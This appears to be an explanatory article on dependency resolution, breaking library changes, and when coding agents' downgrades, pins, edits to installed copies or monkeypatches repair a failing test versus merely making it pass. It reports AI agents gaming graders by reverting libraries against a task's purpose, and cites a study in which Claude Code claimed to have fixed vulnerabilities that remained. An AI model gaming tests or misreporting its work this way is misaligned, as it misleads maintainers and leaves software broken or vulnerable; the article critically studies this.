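# Downgrading, pinning and patching third-party libraries to make failing tests pass

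## How a project gets its libraries and what a passing test shows

A software project usually runs far more code than its developers wrote. The rest comes from third-party libraries, which are packages of code that other people publish and keep changing. Any library that a project needs to run, or to run its tests, is called a dependency. The tests are short programs that call parts of the project and compare the results with what the developers expect. A test can fail because the project's own code is wrong or because a library has changed.

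Developers now often give failing tests to coding agents, which are AI systems that edit files and run commands. An agent can make the tests pass by changing libraries instead of the project's own code. Some of these changes repair a real incompatibility, while others alter the behaviour the tests were meant to check. Knowing how a project gets its libraries helps to distinguish the two.

### From the manifest to the test run

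Take an imagined Python project, `sorter`, that sorts customer messages into categories with the help of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. Its developers declare this in the manifest, the file that lists a project's dependencies and the versions it accepts. In Python the manifest is usually `pyproject.toml`:

```
[project]
name = "sorter"
version = "0.1.0"
dependencies = ["scikit-learn>=0.21"]
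```

The last line allows any version of scikit-learn from 0.21 upwards. The resolver, a component of package managers such as pip and uv, chooses which one to install. Scikit-learn itself needs other libraries, including NumPy, which does arithmetic on arrays. NumPy is therefore an indirect dependency of `sorter`, which cannot run without it even though it isn't listed in the manifest. The resolver has to find versions of all direct and indirect dependencies that together satisfy every declared requirement.

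According to pip's *More on Dependency Resolution*, this problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. It is even harder in Python because pip often has to download a package to get its list of requirements. So pip tries a candidate, starting with the newest version, reads its requirements, and backtracks if they conflict with an earlier choice. If 0.21.3 is the newest scikit-learn when the developers set up `sorter`, and nothing conflicts with it, pip installs that version.

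Astral's package manager, uv, writes the outcome to a lockfile, `uv.lock`, which records the exact version chosen for every dependency. Astral's *Project structure and files* recommends committing this file to the project's version history so that everyone who works on the project installs the same versions. Python has also had a standard lockfile format, `pylock.toml`, since April 2025. The sample file in the Python Packaging User Guide's *pylock.toml Specification* lists NumPy's version, 2.2.3, and a hash for each downloadable file. The installer must check each download against its hash, which is a fingerprint of the file's contents.

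Next, uv installs the packages listed in the lockfile into a folder named `.venv`, beside the manifest. When `sorter` imports scikit-learn, Python loads the installed copy, which is the set of library files in the subfolder `site-packages`. Git, the usual version-control program, ignores `.venv`, so edits made there don't reach a colleague who downloads the project. Finally, the developers type `uv run pytest`, and uv updates the folder to match the lockfile before it starts the tests.

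JavaScript projects that use the package manager npm have the same chain under other names. The manifest is `package.json`, and the installed copies are in `node_modules`. The lockfile records the exact tree of packages so that later installs can reproduce it, according to npm's *package-lock.json* documentation.

### Version numbers and ranges

Many libraries number their releases by the convention in SemVer's *Semantic Versioning 2.0.0*. A version has the form major.minor.patch, as in 3.1.0. Maintainers raise the major number when a change is incompatible with existing uses, the minor number when they add a compatible feature, and the patch number when they make a compatible bug fix. Under this convention, a project that relies on a feature new in 3.1.0 can safely accept any version from 3.1.0 up to, but not including, 4.0.0. While the major number is 0, however, anything may change at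 any time, so an upgrade from scikit-learn 0.21 to 0.22 may break existing uses without violating the convention.

A Python manifest expresses that range as `>=3.1.0,<4.0.0`. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Version specifiers* also gives a shorthand, `~=3.1`, for version 3.1 or later but below 4.0. A pin, such as `==3.1.0`, restricts the dependency to one exact version. *I depended on you and you broke me* (Venturini, Cogo and colleagues, 2021) explains that npm's default is a caret, as in `^4.10.6`, which accepts later features and bug fixes but not version 5. A tilde accepts only bug fixes.

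### Why unchanged code starts to fail

A lockfile keeps a project's library versions fixed. Astral's *Locking and syncing* states that uv does not consider a lockfile outdated when a library releases a new version. The locked version changes when someone asks for an upgrade or edits the manifest so that its range excludes that version. But many installs don't use a lockfile. The project may not have one, or an agent may install from the manifest alone. npm also does not publish `package-lock.json` with a package, so the package's users resolve its dependencies afresh and get whatever versions its ranges allow that day.

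Sooner or later a range admits a release with a breaking change, a change in a library that makes code written for an earlier version fail or behave differently. Venturini and colleagues describe a typical case. The npm package assetgraph-builder used assetgraph, which used terser, a tool that compresses JavaScript, with the range `^4.0.0`. From version 4.3.0, terser wrapped certain functions in an extra pair of parentheses by default. This broke a test in assetgraph-builder that compared the output with a fixed text pattern, even though nobody had edited assetgraph-builder and its manifest did not list terser. The maintainers then changed the test to make the parentheses optional, which seems right, since they made no difference to how the code ran.

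That change arrived in a minor release, which by the convention should have been safe. In the sample that Venturini and colleagues studied, minor and patch releases introduced about equal shares of the changes that broke other packages. Some of this is carelessness, but a maintainer can also break a project by fixing a bug that the project relied on. Sometimes it takes two releases to cause a failure. In November 2015, one of the functions in ember-cli-qunit began returning a different type of object, and a package that used it kept working. Almost three years later, another library, broccoli-plugin, tightened its checks on such objects, and the package failed to install.

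### Breaking changes that show and breaking changes that stay silent

Some breaking changes are easy to trace. TensorFlow, another machine-learning library, moved its function `tf.histogram_summary` to `tf.summary.histogram`, and a program that still calls the old name stops with an error that points to it. Researchers call such a change syntactic because it alters the names, parameters or types that other code uses to call the library. In a compiled language such as Java, the compiler usually catches it. Python and JavaScript have no separate compilation step, so the error tends to appear only when the program reaches the call.

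A behavioural breaking change leaves all of that intact but alters what the library does. *Who Broke Me?* (Chen, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes an example in hubot-coffeepoll, a chat-bot plugin for voting on coffee shops. The plugin called `_.sample()`, from the JavaScript library lodash, with a count of 3 to get three random venues. In lodash 3.10.1 the call returned a list of three. In 4.17.21 the same call ignores the count and returns a single item, and a new function, `_.sampleSize()`, returns the list instead. The plugin still ran, but it stored an empty list of venues. Six of its tests failed, with error messages that named the test file and not lodash.

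A library update can also change a program's results without causing an error. Scikit-learn 0.22 changed the default value of `gamma`, a setting in its classifier `SVC`. In an example from *Unboxing Default Argument Breaking Changes in 1 + 2 Data Science Libraries* (Montandon, Silva and colleagues, 2024), this raised the accuracy of an unchanged program from 0.05 to 0.82. Chen, Bi and colleagues (2026) repeat the example in *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems*, a review of 97 studies, and point out that a test reveals such a change only if it exercises the affected behaviour.

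Behavioural changes are common. In *Towards Better Comprehension of Breaking Changes in the NPM Ecosystem*, Kong, Liu and colleagues (2024) classed 1,034 of the 1,519 breaking changes that npm maintainers had documented as changes of behaviour. They also ran libraries' own tests on 2,724 commits (recorded sets of edits) that the maintainers had marked as breaking, and the tests did not detect the break in 19% of them. One of these undetected changes removed an option for following web redirects. The option matters only when a server sends a redirect, and no test simulated that.

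### What a passing test establishes

The comparisons inside a test are its assertions. A passing test shows that the code met those assertions with the library versions used, which is useful but doesn't establish that the program works. Suppose `sorter` has a single test, which asserts that every message receives some category. If its data behaved as in the example above, the test would pass under both scikit-learn 0.21 and 0.22, even though `sorter`'s accuracy would be 0.05 under the first and 0.82 under the second.

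Now suppose that the test instead compares the categories with a list that the developers saved while they were using 0.21. After an upgrade to 0.22 it fails. There are three places to turn that failure into a pass:

- **The code.** An agent can write `SVC(gamma="auto")` in `sorter`, which asks for the old setting by name.
- **The test.** It can save a new list of expected categories.
- **The library.** It can reinstall 0.21.3.

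Any of the three changes produces the same passing result, but here the new list is probably the right answer, because the other two bring back a classifier that is nearly always wrong. In the coffee-shop plugin, by contrast, rewriting the tests to accept an empty list of venues would hide a real fault, and the code should be changed to call `_.sampleSize()`. Reinstalling lodash 3.10.1 would also bring the three venues back, but whether that is acceptable depends on the target version, which is the library version the finished software has to work with.

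Whether a change is a repair depends on the intended behaviour, which is what the software should do according to the task, the documentation and the purpose of the tests. The location of the change does not settle the question. A failing test is only evidence about the intended behaviour, and it can mislead. *Who Broke Me?* notes that tests written for a library's old behaviour can reject a correct adaptation to the new one.

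### Coding agents, graders and reward hacking

A coding agent is a language model with a set of tools. The model reads the task, takes an action such as opening a file or running a command, and uses the output to choose the next action. It continues until it reports that the work is finished or reaches its step limit. One of the tools is usually a command line, so the agent can change the libraries in any way a developer at the same machine could.

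The grader is the program, model or person that decides whether the agent's work counts as a success. For coding tasks it is very often a program that runs tests. Some may be held-out tests, which the agent cannot see. Test results depend on the installed libraries, so it matters where the grader runs the tests. If it runs them on the machine where the agent worked, it uses every library change the agent left there. If it runs them in a clean environment, a fresh installation made only from the project's committed files, some of those changes disappear.

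Developers of AI models also use test results for training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, the grader scores each attempt, and the training process makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely. The process uses only the score, so if reinstalling an old library earns the same high score as adapting the code, training makes both more likely.

Reward hacking means getting a high score from the grader without achieving the task's purpose, whether or not there is any intention to deceive. Whether a particular command counts as reward hacking depends on that purpose. Venturini and colleagues found that human maintainers often recover from a breaking change by moving to another version of the library. In the repair task that Chen and colleagues set in *Who Broke Me?*, the goal is to make the project work on the new version, so a downgrade is against the rules.

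### Three ways to change a library

An agent has three ways to restore the old categories in `sorter` without changing the code or the test.

The agent can install another version of the library. Replacing the installed version with an older one is a downgrade, which here would take scikit-learn from 0.22 back to 0.21.3. If the agent does this by pinning the version in the manifest, a reviewer can see the change in the manifest and the lockfile.

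It can edit the installed copy by opening the file in `.venv` that defines `SVC` and setting the default of `gamma` back to `"auto"`. Under SemVer, maintainers must not change a version after releasing it, so that a version number always refers to the same contents. After the edit, the library on this machine is still labeled 0.22 but no longer matches that release, and the project's history doesn't record the change because Git ignores `.venv`.

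Or it can replace the library's behaviour at run time. A few lines in the test setup can swap `SVC` for a substitute that always passes `gamma="auto"`. Programmers call this a monkeypatch. It changes a function or class in memory, so the lockfile and the library's installed files stay the same, and the change lasts only for the run that executes those lines. If the lines are in the test setup, the tests run with the old behaviour while the program's users get the new one.

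## Finding why the test fails and what the task allows

Before an agent changes a library, it has to find out whether a library caused the failure, because often none did. Venturini and colleagues ran the tests for 3,230 npm package releases and examined the 1,276 that failed. The package's own code caused 479 of these failures, a change in a library caused 450, and the disappearance of an outside service or a published package caused 261. The researchers couldn't explain the remaining 86. Reinstalling older libraries would have been the wrong response to most of these failures.

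### Diagnosing the failure

Diagnosis starts with reproducing the failure in a clean environment. For `sorter`, this means downloading the project into an empty folder, letting uv build a new `.venv` from the lockfile, and running the tests there. If they pass, the fault lies in the old installation, and rebuilding its `.venv` is the only repair needed. Somebody may have edited a library there and forgotten about it.

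A fix can also work in the agent's own session but fail in a clean install. *VulnBump* (Pasiunaite, McMorrow and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on upgrading libraries with known security holes and checked the results in fresh installations. In one project, Anthropic's agent Claude Code had installed the packages with `--legacy-peer-deps`, a flag that makes npm ignore certain version conflicts. It did not save the flag, so the fix failed in the fresh installation.

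A clean environment can also lack something the tests need. Of the 475 candidate projects that Pasiunaite and colleagues could install and build from a clean copy, only 199 could run even one test. Most of the projects that used pip needed a running service, such as a Postgres database. The agent should also use the version of Python or Node.js that the project declares, and run the failing test several times, because intermittent failures point to timing or randomness.

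The next step is to compare the installed versions with those of the last run that passed. If the project commits its lockfile, Git can show the differences. Otherwise, the logs of the continuous integration service, which runs the tests automatically after each change, may list what it installed. If neither is available, release dates can help reconstruct the earlier versions. In *Using Others’ Tests to Identify Breaking Updates*, Mujahid, Abdalkareem and colleagues (2020) filtered a copy of npm's registry to hide every release published after a chosen day. A range such as `1.2.x` then resolved as it would have on that day.

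If the library versions have changed but the code hasn't, a library is the most likely cause. If only the code has changed, the agent should look at the recent edits. If neither has changed, the cause is probably outside the project, such as a web service that has shut down.

Then the agent should change one library at a time. *BUMP* (2024) collects 571 breaking updates in Java projects. Each is a one-line change to the version of a single library, but a median of two dependencies changed, because a new version often brings others with it. To separate their effects, the agent returns one library to its last passing version, reruns the test, and restores the newer version before trying the next library. These downgrades are experiments, so the agent should make them in a scratch folder, not in the project. If scikit-learn 0.21.3 makes `sorter`'s test pass while everything else stays the same,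 the cause is a change made after 0.21.3. If there are many releases between 0.21.3 and the failing version, the agent can test the middle one and keep halving the interval.

Newer releases are worth trying too. For a library that broke a package in version 1.0.4, for example, Venturini and colleagues would install 1.0.2, 1.0.3 and 1.0.5. If the tests pass with 1.0.5, the maintainers have probably fixed the problem and the agent doesn't need to downgrade. Sometimes the failure involves more than one library, as with ember-cli-qunit and broccoli-plugin, and the agent has to try combinations of versions. The library at fault may also be one that the manifest doesn't list, since 57.8% of the breaking changes the researchers traced came from indirect dependencies.

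Once the agent knows the library and the release, it should read the release notes, which may show whether the maintainers intended the change. Venturini and colleagues found some written record of 78.1% of the breaking changes, in changelogs, issue reports or proposed code changes. If the agent finds no record, it can compare the source code of the two releases or search for other reports of the same error message.

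Agents often skip working out why a test fails. In *Update from Hell*, Luo, He and colleagues (2026) tested ten combinations of model and agent software on 203 library upgrades. The agents inspected the library's code on the machine in 1,463 of the 2,030 runs, but consulted its documentation, release notes or migration guide in only 614. In 361 of the 1,262 failed runs, the agent settled on a wrong cause. That last figure is rough, because the two AI models that labeled the failures agreed only moderately.

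With this evidence the agent can decide where the fault lies:

| Fault | Example | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The project's code | The coffee-shop plugin calls `_.sample()` for three venues, but the new lodash returns one | Call `_.sampleSize()` |
| The test | A test in assetgraph-builder rejects harmless extra parentheses | Accept both forms |
| The library | A release of front-matter stops with an error because of a slip in its own code | Use a working release |
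| The installation | An agent installed packages with a flag that it didn't save | Save the setting and reinstall |

The hardest part is telling whether the project's code or the library is at fault. Even when a new release caused the failure, the release may not be faulty, because the project may have relied on behavior that was never guaranteed. Venturini and colleagues could not separate these cases in their sample, since libraries rarely come with a formal specification. The library is more likely to be at fault when unrelated projects break in the same way. Mujahid and colleagues took ten releases that developers had abandoned for an older version, and ran the tests of other projects that used the same library. For six of the ten, tests that had passed on the older version failed on the newer one.

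### Four conditions for a repair

The diagnosis establishes what went wrong, but not what the agent may do about it. A library change is a repair if it meets four conditions:

1. The task left that library open to change.
2. The intended behaviour holds in the environment where people will use the software.
3. The change does not silently remove anything that the tests fail to cover.
4. The agent discloses the change.

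The first condition exists because a library version can be part of what someone asked for. If the developers want `sorter` to work with scikit-learn 0.22, reinstalling 0.21.3 makes the test pass but leaves the work undone. The condition depends on the task's purpose as well as its wording, because hardly any task lists the libraries an agent may change. If only the wording counted, the condition would either forbid almost every change or permit any change the agent likes. A request to move to a new version rules out staying on the old one, even if nobody wrote that down.

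Sometimes the task itself is mistaken, for example because the requested version has a serious bug. Even then, the agent should explain the problem and ask before using another version. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, also requires an agent to keep to the agreed scope, even when going beyond it seems to be in the user's interest, and to seek approval for anything wider.

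The second condition is about where the software runs after the agent has finished. In 23 of Claude Code's failed attempts in *VulnBump*, the secure release of a library needed a newer version of Python than the project used. The agent applied the fix only for newer versions, so the project, which ran on an older one, kept the vulnerable release. Ordinary safety checks can miss such problems. Luo and colleagues mention an automated library upgrade at Spotify, reported in September 2026, that passed the company's checks and then failed after deployment.

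An agent seldom has access to the production system, and a published package may run on thousands of different machines, so this condition can't require proof. A clean environment with the declared language version is usually the closest substitute, and the agent should say that this is what it tested.

Experiments on how much tests miss support the third condition. *Leveraging the Crowd for Dependency Management* (2024) cites a study by Hejderup and Gousios in which projects' tests detected, on average, only 47% of artificial faults in direct dependencies and 35% in indirect ones. Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, found a similar gap for ordinary programming tasks. They used 212 past changes to open-source projects, each of which had introduced a defect that someone repaired a median of 88 days later. Eleven models attempted the original tasks.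 On average, they passed the original tests in 60.7% of cases, but both passed them and avoided the defect in only 14.8%.

Nobody can list everything a project might lose when it changes library versions, so the third condition requires only a search of the likely places: the release notes between the two versions, the published security warnings, and the other parts of the project that call the library. The condition also allows losses that the maintainers know about and accept, such as a feature that `sorter` never uses.

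An agent needs to disclose the change because it can't fully verify the other conditions itself, and other people can only check a change they know about. Disclosure seems the easiest condition to drop because it doesn't affect the software, and a program can work perfectly after an agent pins the right version without telling anyone. Disclosure also can't replace the other conditions. An agent that installs a version the task ruled out is still wrong, even if it explains its reasons at length.

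An agent does more harm by falsely claiming a fix than by failing to explain a correct pin. When Claude Code worked without a vulnerability scanner, it failed 124 of the 307 upgrades in *VulnBump*, and in 70 of those failures it claimed to have fixed vulnerabilities that were still there. A maintainer who believed the claim would have stopped looking for them. If a correct pin is unexplained, the next developer has to guess whether it is safe to remove, but one sentence in the agent's report prevents this.

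### The same edit under two tasks

Suppose a researcher wants to run `sorter` exactly as it ran in 2019, to check figures in an old report. A fresh install from the manifest brings in a much newer scikit-learn, and the saved categories no longer match. The agent changes the manifest line to `scikit-learn==0.21.3` and the test passes. This is a repair, even though the old classifier was nearly always wrong, because the researcher asked for the program as it behaved in 2019.

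Now suppose the developers ask the agent to make `sorter` work with scikit-learn 0.22. The agent makes the same edit, and the same test passes. This time the agent has failed the task, because its edit keeps `sorter` from running with 0.22.

A reviewer who sees only the changed line and the passing test cannot tell these two cases apart. The documentation of Gradle, a build tool for Java and related languages, lists several good reasons for holding an indirect dependency at an older version. The latest release may have a bug, the project may need an older interface, or it may not use the features for which another library requires the newer version. But the same page advises developers to consider updating their own code first, and in a migration task that update is the assigned work. Luo and colleagues built this requirement into their test tasks by keeping an upgrade only if the human developers'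 repair failed the hidden tests without the new library version.

### Four hard cases

A test can fail because a library's release is faulty. Version 0.2.0 of the npm package front-matter had a typo that repeated a variable's name in its declaration, which caused an error when the code ran. The maintainers fixed it almost a year later, in version 0.2.2. In the meantime, a project that used the package could fail even if its own code and tests were correct. In such a case, downgrading to a working release is a valid fix, unless the task requires the faulty one.

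Developers often downgrade a library to avoid a faulty release. Mujahid and colleagues found commits whose only change was to lower a library's version number, and these pointed to 1,880 possibly faulty releases of 909 npm packages. But a downgrade also discards the newer release's improvements, and it tends to stay in place after the fault is gone. So an agent should first look for a later release that works. In the sample of Venturini and colleagues, developers of affected packages responded to a breaking change by changing the library's version, replacing it or removing it in 28 cases, and 20 of these were upgrades. If only an older version works, the agent should note beside the version restriction which fault it avoids, so that someone can lift the restriction later. If the task specifies the faulty release, the agent can work around the fault in the project's code or report that the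 requested version doesn't work.

When a security fix breaks a test, the old version passes the tests but still has the vulnerability. In *VulnBump*, three agents attempted the same 307 upgrades, and each left the project installing, building and passing its tests in about 93% of them. But Claude Code, when it had no vulnerability scanner, removed the targeted vulnerabilities in only 63.5%. Leaving a library alone rarely breaks anything, so test results don't distinguish an agent that avoids the upgrade from one that completes it. Snyk, which sells a scanner, wrote the study, its own agent came first, and its database determined which versions counted as vulnerable. Those are reasons for caution about the ranking, but they don't change the fact that a project can pass its tests and still be vulnerable.

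The right response depends on why the test fails. If the new release renamed a function, the project's code has to change. If the new release rejects a dangerous input that the test expects it to accept, the test should change, because passing it would require restoring the vulnerability. Returning to the vulnerable release isn't an acceptable fix, even if disclosed, because software is supposed to be safe to run. Only the maintainers can decide to accept that risk for a while, perhaps because no attacker can reach the affected function.

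A smaller upgrade is often available. In Snyk's data on its customers' projects, only about a quarter of fixes required a new major version. Smaller upgrades are usually less disruptive, but 10 of the 189 minor and patch upgrades in the study broke the build or the tests for at least one agent.

A test can fail after a library upgrade because the last digit of a result has changed. Computers store most fractions approximately and round after each operation, so the order in which numbers are added can affect the last digit of the sum. In Python, `(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3` gives 0.6000000000000001, while `0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3)` gives 0.6. If a new version of NumPy switched from the first order to the second because it is faster, a test that requires exactly the first result would fail, although both results are equally good for ordinary purposes.

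The fault is usually in the test, which should accept any result within a stated tolerance. Downgrading NumPy would give up the newer version's other improvements to preserve a last digit that usually doesn't matter. The tolerance has to be based on what the number is used for. If an agent widens it just until the test passes, it still doesn't know whether the result is accurate enough. Sometimes the last digit does matter, for instance when someone needs to reproduce a published calculation exactly, or when a tiny difference pushes a value across a threshold. Pinning the old version can be correct when exact reproduction is needed.

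Some numerical failures that look like rounding errors come from a change in the library's behavior. Luo and colleagues describe an upgrade of the query engine Gremlin from version 3.7.4 to 3.8.0 in the database ArcadeDB. One test added 1 to the largest whole number that fits in the data type `long`. The new version stops with an overflow error, which its upgrade guide lists as a deliberate breaking change. No tolerance would make the test pass, so the test had to expect the error instead.

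A test may fail after a library upgrade because its expected value came from a bug in the old version. Imagine a billing program that uses a date library to count the days in a rental. The library counts one day too many, and the developers copied its answer, 31, into a test. A new release corrects the count to 30, and the test fails. Reinstalling the old version would make the test pass but overcharge customers again, so the developers should change the expected value to 30.

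Tests often have to change along with a library. In 142 of the 203 upgrades that Luo and colleagues collected, the human developers had revised existing expectations or test data to match the new version. But because blaming the test is also the most convenient conclusion for an agent, the agent needs evidence besides the failure itself, such as a release note listing the old count as a bug or a contract that defines a rental day. Similarly, Pasiunaite and colleagues let their agents adapt tests to a library's new names and interfaces, but did not let them edit tests merely to make them pass.

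The bug may also have become part of the intended behaviour. If another system has stored years of invoices with the old count, the program may have to keep producing that count for those records. The developers can then write a compatibility shim, a small function that returns the old count where they need it, and use the corrected library everywhere else.

### When the task says nothing about libraries

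Many requests amount to "fix the failing tests". OpenAI's *Model Spec* says that when a user pastes in code and its test failures without any instruction, the model should work out what the user probably wants, and state its assumptions if that is unclear. When the model acts as an agent, it should also prefer steps that are easy to reverse, and it should record what it did. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) do not mention these rules in the list of changes for the August 2026 version.

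When a test fails, the agent should usually adapt the project's code to the installed version of the library if it can do so soundly. If a library has to change, the agent should make the change in the manifest and the lockfile, in a separate commit, so that one command can undo it. The agent's report should give the old and new versions, the cause of the failure, anything the chosen version lacks, and how to reverse the change.

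In the `sorter` example, the request might mention only the failing test. If the developers have a set of correctly labelled messages, the agent can measure accuracy under both versions of scikit-learn, find that 0.22 is far better, and save the new list of categories. If they don't, the agent can't tell which list is right. It can restrict scikit-learn to versions below 0.22 for now and explain that the default value of `gamma` has changed. Its report should call the restriction temporary, because nobody has yet established that the old categories are the intended ones.

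An edit that is easy to undo can still have effects that are hard to reverse. If `sorter` sends complaints to the wrong department for a month, removing the pin won't bring back the customers who left. So when a change will reach users before anyone reads the report, the agent should ask first. It shouldn't ask about every trivial step, because people may start approving requests without reading them, a risk OpenAI also points out. If nobody answers and the stakes are high, the agent can leave the test failing and hand over the diagnosis.

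## Downgrading and pinning a library

When a new release of a library breaks a test, the quickest fix is usually to go back to an older one. An agent can do that with a single install command, but this changes only the installed copy. uv restores the locked version the next time someone runs `uv run pytest`. A lasting downgrade has to go into the manifest, where it limits which versions the resolver can choose.

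### What each edit installs

Suppose `sorter` also uses `langguess`, an invented library that guesses which language a message is in. It has three releases:

- Version 1.4.0 was the newest when the developers wrote the manifest.
- Version 1.5.2 fixes a crash on empty messages.
- Version 2.0.0 fixes a memory leak. It also returns the code `en-GB` for British English, where earlier versions returned `en`.

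The manifest accepts `langguess>=1.4.0`, so a fresh install brings in 2.0.0. But `sorter` has rules for `en` and none for `en-GB`, so a test fails. The lasting repair is to add the new codes to `sorter`. Until the developers have time for that, an agent can hold the library back in several ways:

| Edit | Requirement in the manifest | Installs now | Fixes given up | Installs after 2.0.1 comes out |
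|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | `>=1.4.0` | 2.0.0 | None | 2.0.1 |
| Upper limit | `>=1.4.0,<2` | 1.5.2 | Memory leak | 1.5.2 |
| Exact pin on 1.5.2 | `==1.5.2` | 1.5.2 | Memory leak | 1.5.2 |
| Exact pin on 1.4.0 | `==1.4.0` | 1.4.0 | Memory leak and crash | 1.4.0 |
| Exclusion | `>=1.4.0,!=2.0.0` | 1.5.2 | Memory leak | 2.0.1 |

The upper limit and the pin on 1.5.2 have the same effect today. If the maintainers later publish a 1.5.3 that also fixes the memory leak, only the upper limit will allow it. The exclusion is a poor choice here because the maintainers changed the codes on purpose, so 2.0.1 will also return `en-GB` and the test will fail again. An exclusion suits a release with a bug that the next release fixes.

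In a project with a lockfile, uv keeps the locked version 1.5.2 even after someone deletes `<2` from the manifest, because 1.5.2 still fits. To get the newer release back, someone also has to ask uv for an upgrade.

Sometimes the manifest doesn't list the library. Say `sorter` gets `langguess` only through `mailclean`, another invented library. `mailclean` often handles empty messages, so it requires `langguess>=1.5.2`. If the agent adds `langguess<2` to `sorter`'s manifest, the resolver combines the two requirements and installs 1.5.2. If the agent adds `langguess==1.4.0` instead, no version satisfies both requirements and the resolver stops with an error.

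An override avoids that error. In uv, the setting `override-dependencies = ["langguess==1.4.0"]` replaces every other requirement for the library, so `mailclean` runs with a release that its developers had ruled out. The failing test passes, but the crash on empty messages returns. The setting also has no effect outside the project, so anyone who installs `sorter` as a package still gets 2.0.0.

Gradle, a build tool for Java projects, defaults to the highest version of a library among the project's direct and indirect dependencies. Its guide describes a project that needs version 1.9 of the encoding library Commons Codec but also uses HttpClient, which brings in 1.10. If the developers declare 1.9 with the keyword `strictly`, Gradle uses the older version, and its dependency listing shows the change as `1.10 -> 1.9`. A single strict version can cause an error when another library needs a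 newer one, so the guide recommends a strict range with a preferred version inside it.

Gradle also has a stronger setting, `force`, which overrides all other requirements. It applies to one named group of libraries at a time, such as those used for compiling. If an agent forces 1.9 only for compiling, the tests may still run with 1.10.

### Downgrading by deleting an operator

A developer can also downgrade a library by accident. Suppose a JavaScript project lists a library as `"^1.4.0"`, and npm has installed 1.5.2, the newest version in that range. The developer wants to stay on 1.5.2 and deletes the caret. This changes the requirement to `"1.4.0"`, so the next install replaces 1.5.2 with 1.4.0. The number after the caret is only the lowest version allowed, and it often dates from when someone first added the library.

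Rombaut, Cogo and colleagues follow such a change over time in *There’s no Such Thing as a Free Lunch* (2023). A package accepts `^1.0.0` of a library and receives 1.0.1 when it is released. Its developers then remove the caret, which returns the package to 1.0.0 and keeps it there when 1.0.2 is released. When they restore the caret, the package goes directly to 1.0.2.

The same thing happens in Python when someone replaces `>=` with `==`. In `sorter`, that edit would downgrade `langguess` from 2.0.0 to 1.4.0, skipping a version that works. To keep a library at its installed version, an agent should copy that version number from the lockfile into the manifest.

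### Why developers downgrade

Cogo, Oliva and Hassan, in *An Empirical Study of Dependency Downgrades in the npm Ecosystem*, collected the manifests of 461,548 npm packages, covering December 2010 to July 2017. For each release of a package, they worked out which versions of its libraries npm would have installed. They counted a downgrade whenever one of those versions was lower than in the package's previous release. Some packages maintain an old and a new series side by side, so the researchers compared each release with its predecessor in the same series if there was one. They found 19,651 downgrades in 10,967 releases. Of these downgrades, 52% affected libraries that the package needs to run, and the rest affected development tools such as test frameworks.

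To learn the reasons for the downgrades, they read the commit messages, release notes and discussions for a random sample of 371 of these releases. They sorted the downgrades into two kinds. A reactive downgrade responds to a problem caused by a particular version, while a preventive one is meant to avoid problems with future versions.

Many of the reactive downgrades responded to a defect. For example, version 2.2.1 of the library tar broke one package's build, and the developers of brokerjs returned to an older css-loader because rebuilding their project had become very slow. In other cases the library worked as its maintainers intended, but not as the package needed. The blogging platform Ghost went back to version 2.1.1 of a database library after a change in how the library handled character sets. According to the commit message, the downgrade would last until the issue was fixed or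 Ghost had a good way to deal with it.

The remaining reactive cases involved incompatibilities. One package went back to jQuery 2 because jQuery UI required it, and several others used old releases that still ran on early versions of Node.js.

These are sound reasons, because in each case the developers had found something that worked in the old version and not in the new one. So a downgrade in a project's history, or in an agent's proposed change, isn't suspicious in itself. However, Cogo and colleagues don't report how common each reason was, and they could only find reasons that somebody had written down. None of the messages they read mentioned a security vulnerability.

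Preventive downgrades have a weaker justification, because nobody has found a fault in the version that the project gives up. After two small updates broke Parse Server, one of its developers suggested pinning every library to prevent a repeat. In some projects, an automated tool proposed pinning every library by removing the range operator from each line of the manifest.

In 49% of the study's 19,651 downgrades, developers replaced a version range with an exact version. In 68% of those, or about a third of all downgrades, they kept the number and removed only the range operator. Some of these developers may have wanted exactly that version, but the pattern is what one would expect if many hadn't checked which version they were using. In another 37% of downgrades, the requirement remained a range, often a tighter one.

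A downgrade increases a project's technical lag, which is how far its libraries are behind the newest releases. Cogo and colleagues measured the increase by counting the releases a downgrade skips. In their example, a package's developers update a library from 1.1.1 to 1.1.2, have trouble, and go back to 1.0.0. This skips three releases, although returning to 1.1.1 would have undone the update. They judged that 13% of downgrades added unnecessary lag in this way, because the developers went back further than the previous update had moved them forward.

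Most downgrades were more careful. In 75.5% of the releases that contained a downgrade, the developers downgraded only one library, even though many of these packages used more than ten. In 70% of the cases where they went back a whole major version, they returned to the version they had originally used, which suggests that an upgrade hadn't worked out.

Developers took a median of about 35 days to downgrade a library after the update that led them to do so. They reacted faster when they had made the update themselves. Of those downgrades, 37.1% came within a day, compared with 3.8% when a version range had let in the new version automatically. Cogo and colleagues suspect that the library at fault is easier to find after a deliberate update, which supports the advice to change one library at a time.

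Rombaut and colleagues studied Greenkeeper, a bot that ran an npm project's tests whenever one of its libraries had a new release. If the tests failed on a release that the project's range accepted, the bot opened a report and, without diagnosing the failure, tried pinning the library to the previous version. The pin failed to solve the problem in over two-thirds of these attempts. Although the bot had changed only the library version, the researchers found that when a pin failed, the cause was often unrelated to the library, such as a badly configured test service. An agent that pins a library and still sees the test fail should therefore remove the pin and look elsewhere for the cause.

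### Stopgaps that maintainers later lifted

In January 2024, pytest-asyncio, a plugin for testing asynchronous Python code, didn't yet work with pytest 8. This new major version of the test tool had changed how it collects tests. The proposal *Constrain the maximum supported pytest version to pytest <8* gave that reason and cited issue 737. According to the plugin's *Changelog*, version 0.23.4 declared the incompatibility on 28 January, and version 0.23.5 declared compatibility on 9 February, citing the same issue. In the manifest, the maintainers changed `pytest >= 7.0.0,<8` to `pytest >= 7.0.0,<9`.

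The limit lasted twelve days. During that time, a fresh install of the plugin's newest release included a compatible version of pytest. Anyone who wondered about the limit could follow the issue number to the explanation.

The same maintainers also advised some users to stay on an old release. Version 0.23 of pytest-asyncio changed how the plugin manages event loops, which schedule asynchronous code, and broke some existing test suites. In the notes for every release from 0.23.3 to 0.23.8, the maintainers told affected users to continue with 0.21 until the problem was resolved. In April 2024 they released 0.21.2 so that those users could run the plugin with pytest 8.2. The notes for 0.24.0, which was released that August and added new settings for event loops, no longer include the advice.

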